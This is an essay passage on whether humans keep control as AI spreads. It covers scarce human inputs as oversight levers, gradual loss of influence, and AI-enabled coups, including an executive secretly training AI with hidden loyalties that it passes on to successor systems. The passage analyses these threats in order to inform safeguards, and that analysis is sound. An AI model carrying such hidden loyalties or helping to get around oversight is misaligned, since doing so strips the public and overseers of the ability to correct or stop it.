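Who gets the gain also depends on how easily rivals can copy the invention. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, which sets out the same theory, attributes this to the nature of the technology and the strength of its legal protection. If five companies sell equally good AI agents, competition keeps prices low, and more of the gain goes to whoever supplies the scarce human input. A company whose agents are far better than the rest can keep more of the gain.

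Almost anyone could supply many of the inputs that AI needs from humans. Suppose an AI-run company gains $100,000 a year from having a legal owner. If only one person could fill the role, that person could demand nearly all of the gain. But if a million adults would do it for $3,000 a year, the price stays near $3,000 even when the company's gain rises to $10 million. An owner who asked for more, or who questioned a decision, would be replaced. Giving AI its own legal standing, as some have proposed, would remove even this small income.

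AI can also turn a specialised human asset into a generic one, as when an agent supplies an electrician's knowledge through an earpiece.

People whose input stays scarce may still not control its supply. Doctors' signatures, for example, are scarce because the law requires a licence, but a legislature could make them less scarce by licensing more doctors, or license software to sign instead.

Even a very profitable bottleneck may give its owner little control. Jones counts the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML among the economy's weak links. Makers of the most advanced chips need these machines, so ASML earns a lot, but it doesn't control what the chips compute. The Dutch government, however, has used this bottleneck to influence events by refusing to let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China.

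### Why a scarce human step attracts a replacement

As the other steps in a process get cheaper, the human step becomes more valuable, and so does replacing it. Suppose a firm earns p from each finished case, all the steps except the human one cost k, and one person can handle N cases a year. If the firm has more cases than people to handle them, an extra person is worth

N × (p − k)

a year, before wages. Let p be $100 and N be 1,000. When the other steps cost $80, an extra person is worth $20,000. If AI cuts that cost to $5, and the shortage of people keeps the price at $100, an extra person is worth $95,000.

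A machine that did the human step equally well would be worth just as much, so the shortage that lets people ask for higher pay also gives developers a reason to build one. Ignoring running costs, a machine that cost $300 million to develop and did the work of 1,000 extra people would pay for itself in 15 years at the old costs and in just over three at the new ones.

AI has so far helped radiologists without replacing them. Jones recalls Geoffrey Hinton saying in 2016 that we should stop training radiologists, but notes that there are more of them today, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. Jones expects wages to fall in jobs where AI takes over every task, such as driving for Uber.

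An input that steers AI without slowing it, such as a board's vote, is less likely to be removed at first, because removing it saves almost nothing. But once the board blocks a plan, getting around the board is worth as much as the plan. A company that would gain $1 billion if a legislature dropped a human-approval rule could spend $50 million on lobbying and expect to profit even if the chance of success were only one in ten. China also had more reason to develop its own chipmaking machines after the Dutch refused to export their most advanced ones. People can therefore hold a veto for years without knowing whether it would last once they used it to block something valuable.

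### Five conditions for steering AI

An oversight lever lets its holders change what AI does by refusing. For a bottleneck to give the public that kind of influence for long, it has to meet five conditions:

1. Nobody and nothing else can supply the input.
2. The holders can act together, so a company can't simply keep asking until somebody agrees.
3. They know enough to recognise a bad decision.
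4. They can afford to refuse.
5. They act for the public and not only for themselves.

How much control a bottleneck gives humans depends heavily on whether the people in it can substitute for one another or must act together. Suppose ten doctors can each approve an AI's prescriptions, and each would refuse a dangerous one 90% of the time. If the company may ask all ten and needs only one signature, the chance that every doctor refuses is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the dangerous prescription goes out about 65% of the time. If the rules instead require three named doctors to agree, it goes out only once in a thousand times, provided the doctors don't share the same blind spots.

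A large company can face the same problem as a single doctor. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts that Anthropic would not let the US government use its AI for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. In February 2026 the government banned Anthropic from federal contracts, and other AI companies, notably OpenAI, quickly took the business. Anthropic knew what it objected to and was willing to lose the business, but it couldn't stop competitors from replacing it.

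The table scores the four human-held inputs on these conditions as of late 2026.

| Condition | Verification | Legal standing | Trust | Physical actuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute | Partly: machines check proofs and much code, but not ten-year investments | Partly: almost any adult can own a company on paper, but prescribing takes a licence | Partly: a wealthy parent company can take an insurer's place | Partly: robots can't yet do most repairs, but many people will run errands |
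| Holders can act together | No: most checkers work for separate, competing firms | Partly: professions have organisations, but paper owners don't | Partly: a few insurers can change their terms together, but customers are scattered | Partly: unions can strike, but people hired by the errand can't |
| They know when to refuse | Partly: experts do, until they lose practice | Partly: a doctor may examine the case, but a paper owner sees nothing | Partly: insurers investigate, but have few past losses to study | No: each worker may see only one small part of the plan |
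| They can afford to refuse | No: the employer can skip the check or hire another checker | Partly: signing carelessly risks a licence, but refusing risks a job | Yes: an insurer can sell other policies | Partly: a union may have savings, but an errand worker loses the fee |
| They act for the public | Partly: many work for the firm they check | Partly: professional duties compete with clients' wishes | No: insurers mainly avoid losses that they would have to pay | Partly: soldiers swear to uphold the law, but most strikers want better pay |

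These scores are rough judgments about large groups. A government safety inspector, for instance, would score higher than the typical checker on nearly every row. But none of the four inputs clearly meets all five conditions, and strength on one doesn't make up for failing another. An insurer loses little by refusing to insure a dangerous AI company, but the refusal has little effect if the company's parent can pay for accidents itself.

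Public authorities come closer to having lasting control. When California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023, Cruise couldn't get a California permit from anyone else. The regulators didn't need thousands of drivers or passengers to agree, they didn't depend on Cruise for income, and their job was to protect the public. Their weak point was information, since officials said the company had withheld video of the accident. Their power also ended at the state border. Several of the disagreements about lasting control are about whether governments will keep this power and whom they will use it for.

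### Does influence depend on being needed?

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues published the most general argument that human influence will fade. They argue that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over those roles, these institutions have less reason to serve people, even if nobody plans a takeover and every AI system does what its owner wants.

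Suppose taxes on wages supply 80% of a government's revenue. A general strike would soon leave it short of money, and it has a strong financial reason to keep workers healthy and educated. If taxes on AI companies supplied 80% instead, a strike would threaten at most a fifth of the revenue. The government could still choose to look after its citizens, but it would no longer have the same financial reason to.

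People could use the state to protect their economic position, by taxing AI or reserving jobs for humans. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that benefit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. If these companies win weaker rules, they become richer and can campaign harder for the next change. A law that looks secure today would therefore face stronger opposition every year.

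Competition could cause people to lose influence even if nobody decides to take it from them. *Human empowerment in an AI society* compares this kind of outcome to an endless arms race, which no participant wanted and none can leave on its own. For example, a hospital that keeps human managers may lose patients or close if its competitors save money by using AI agents.

Being needed does not guarantee influence. After the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, labour became scarce almost everywhere. Wages in England rose despite a law meant to hold them down, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later bound peasants more tightly to the land. Scarcity gave peasants bargaining power, but the outcome also depended on who controlled the courts and the soldiers.

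People can also have influence without being economically necessary. Retired people are among the most powerful groups of voters in many democracies, where the law gives everyone one vote regardless of what they produce. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners benefit from a system in which other people still staff the army, collect the taxes and count the votes. That reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend less on employment in general and more on who runs those institutions.

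Oil states are a rough comparison, because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxes on wages, and many give their citizens little say. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Political scientists still disagree about how much oil harms democracy. If AI revenue has similar effects, countries with strong institutions might keep them for a long time, while weaker democracies would be in more danger.

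Some people question whether losing power would be bad at all. European aristocrats lost power during the Industrial Revolution, and many of their descendants still live comfortably. But the people who gained power chose to respect property rights that protected the aristocrats too. The comparison is reassuring only if whoever controls AI makes a similar choice.

*Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) illustrates the problem with relying on legal rights by quoting James Madison, who doubted that "parchment barriers" would be enough against people seeking power. Madison's remedy was to give each branch of government the means and a selfish motive to resist the others. This suggests that a right to human review of AI decisions will last longer if somebody powerful, such as a court or a rival agency, loses something when others ignore that right.

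### When soldiers can refuse

Unlike a gradual loss of influence, a coup might leave no time to respond. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that the need for human cooperation has always limited what rulers can do. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and their reluctance to obey illegal orders is a check on power that AI systems loyal to one person would remove.

Suppose a coup needs 1,000 soldiers, and each has a 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. In reality, soldiers watch one another. In a stable democracy, they expect their comrades to stay loyal to its institutions, which makes a coup harder to start. But once a coup seems to be succeeding, seeing others join could lead undecided soldiers to join too. If the plotters had 1,000 obedient machines instead,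 they wouldn't need to persuade any soldiers.

Forethought describes three ways to get such a force:

- A head of state or commander could openly make military AI loyal to themselves, perhaps by insisting during a crisis that it obey them.
- An executive at an AI company could secretly train its AI to be loyal to them, then have that AI pass the hidden loyalty on to the systems it builds, including systems sold to the army.
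- A small group with exclusive access to the best AI could hack other people's machines or quickly build weapons of its own.

Once a coup had succeeded, strikes and civil disobedience would have less effect, because the new rulers could replace the strikers. They could eventually replace their own supporters too.

This argument is stronger because it doesn't require AI to take over much of the economy. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. A coup could therefore succeed while nurses, electricians and hospital boards were still indispensable. The value of human cooperation as a check depends mostly on people keeping control of a few institutions, such as the army, the police and the companies that build the most advanced AI.

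The main reason to doubt this danger is that it assumes AI far beyond today's, including machines that fully replace soldiers. Today's robots are unlikely to occupy a capital soon. But a small force of drones needs much less dexterity than a household robot, and military competition gives governments a reason to deploy machines before they have tested them thoroughly. The physical bottleneck probably delays the danger by some years, though nobody can say how many.

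Forethought proposes new checks to replace the lost one. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup, and have outsiders audit it for secret loyalties. The AI would also refuse illegal orders. This last proposal conflicts with a common idea of human control, because an AI that can refuse a general's illegal order must judge for itself what is illegal. If it judges badly, it could disobey a lawful order in a war. An AI that obeys every order avoids this problem, but it would also obey someone plotting a coup. Splitting command among several people seems safer than relying on either kind of AI, and it leaves humans able to refuse.

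### The case for continued human control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades and that control will remain mainly with people and organisations. They expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's work.

Their case rests on the many steps between an AI's abilities and its effects. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published in September 2025, separates four stages: building models, turning models into products, users learning to work with them, and changes to organisations and laws. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious, and a better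 language model doesn't change aviation rules.

At each stage, individuals, companies and governments can decide how to use AI. Many limits on AI lie outside the AI itself, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence. They also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. That prediction matters because an AI that could persuade voters and legislators could remove almost any legal limit.

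The rapid progress of 2026 is consistent with this view, because Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's abilities to improve quickly and its social effects to lag behind. Waymo's long wait for permits fits their account well, and so does the gap between how much code AI writes and how much software is released by companies.

The software company that relaxed human review to double its output fits less well, because nobody outside the company required the old standard. An external limit holds AI back only while somebody maintains it, and a firm that profits from deploying AI unchecked may stop maintaining it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for this when they write that many limits "are (and should be)" external. They describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction, but the prescription works only if someone carries it out.

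Critics also object to comparing AI with earlier technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that its effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with what came before. Jones and Tonetti's simulations support this point, since their paths with and without lasting human work look alike for decades. Slow change now is good evidence that people have time, but we can't infer much from it about who will be in control afterwards.

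Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to know what comes after the world they describe, and they admit that if they are wrong, they may be completely wrong. Their view is therefore more compatible with that of Kulveit and colleagues than it first appears. Adoption could take forty years and people could make real decisions at every stage, yet each decision could leave the public slightly less able to influence the next. Slow adoption would help only if people used the time to strengthen institutions such as courts, regulators and elections.

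Slow adoption across society offers less protection against a coup, because one army or one AI company could move much faster than everyone else. But an ambitious leader would still face the procurement rules, courts and rival agencies that slow adoption elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case about the ordinary economy, where thousands of organisations have to change before AI's effects spread, while Forethought's case is stronger for the few places where a single decision could give one person a great deal of power.

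### Damage needs only one broken link

Human bottlenecks may slow the benefits of AI much more than the harms. Jones points out that fast growth requires automating nearly all of an economy's weak links, while serious damage may require breaking only one. AI that is superhuman at software could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before it could run a hospital.

Suppose a city depends on 20 essential systems, such as power, water and payments, and an attacker has a 1% chance of disabling each one. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Making 19 of them perfectly secure would still leave the 1% risk from the last. If every system has a backup that fails independently of it, with the same 1% chance, the risk of losing any system along with its backup is about 0.2%. A software flaw shared by a main system and its backup would remove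 most of that benefit.

Attackers can also ignore most of the human-held inputs. A company selling an AI doctor needs a licence, an insurer, patients who trust it and some proof that it works, while a criminal using AI to break into a bank needs none of these. Rules that require human approval can therefore delay useful AI by years while barely affecting attackers.

Physical work is the main exception. In a slide presentation, Jones gives the example of a virus deadlier than Ebola that causes no symptoms for three months. AI might help design it, but someone would still have to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. Suppliers of those materials can check who is buying, so this bottleneck could be useful for oversight. An AI needs no comparable step to act on a computer that it can reach over the internet.

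If harm arrives before most of the benefits, it makes sense to spend on safety early. Economists commonly value a life at about $10 million, and Jones calculates that at this value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of US GDP a year. The calculation doesn't account for whether the spending would work. Jones thinks about $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, would be easy to justify. He also asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety, since the companies don't bear the full cost of the risks they create.

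### Handing control over willingly

People might also give up control because they prefer AI's decisions. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI if it can do so safely. It also cites Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" we really want to turn decisions over to AI. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse.

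Executives at other companies had already spoken against the idea, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI leader, opposed any "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said people should have agency over the future. Anthropic told Axios that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to democratic processes and accused Axios of blurring the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that his reply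 didn't address his earlier remarks.

Most of those remarks fit his distinction. The hardest to fit is a passage in a 2024 essay about a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Amodei offered this as one possibility, perhaps based on human values, and not as a plan, but deciding how to distribute resources is a large part of governing.

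The best argument for handing over some decisions is that refusing can lead to deaths. If Waymo's own analysis is right, human drivers would have had hundreds more injury crashes than its cars did over the same distance. Once AI is clearly safer, anyone who insists on human drivers has to justify the additional injuries. The crash record doesn't settle who should decide how fast the cars may go or which neighbourhoods they serve. Those choices depend on what people want, and a city council could keep making them without delaying any journeys.

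Many small tasks can also add up to something like government. An agent that schedules scans at one hospital is completing a task, but if every hospital in a country used the same agent, its rule for ranking patients would in effect be national health policy, although no legislature had voted for it. Amodei's distinction holds only if somebody watches for the point where tasks become policy and takes the larger decision back.

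Whether people can reverse a decision is probably a better test than whether it counts as a task. California removed Cruise's driverless cars from its streets with a suspension order, and human taxi drivers were still available. A decision to let AI build its own successors without close supervision would be much harder to reverse. In the post Castro quotes, Amodei says this could make AI's abilities grow faster than people can control or adapt to, and he supports keeping human supervision of that work.

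Taking decisions back from AI also gets harder as people lose practice in making them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They might keep the legal right to overrule AI without knowing when to use it. A country that had let AI do all its driving could teach people to drive again in a few months, but one that had let AI decide all its court cases for thirty years would have few experienced judges left to take over.
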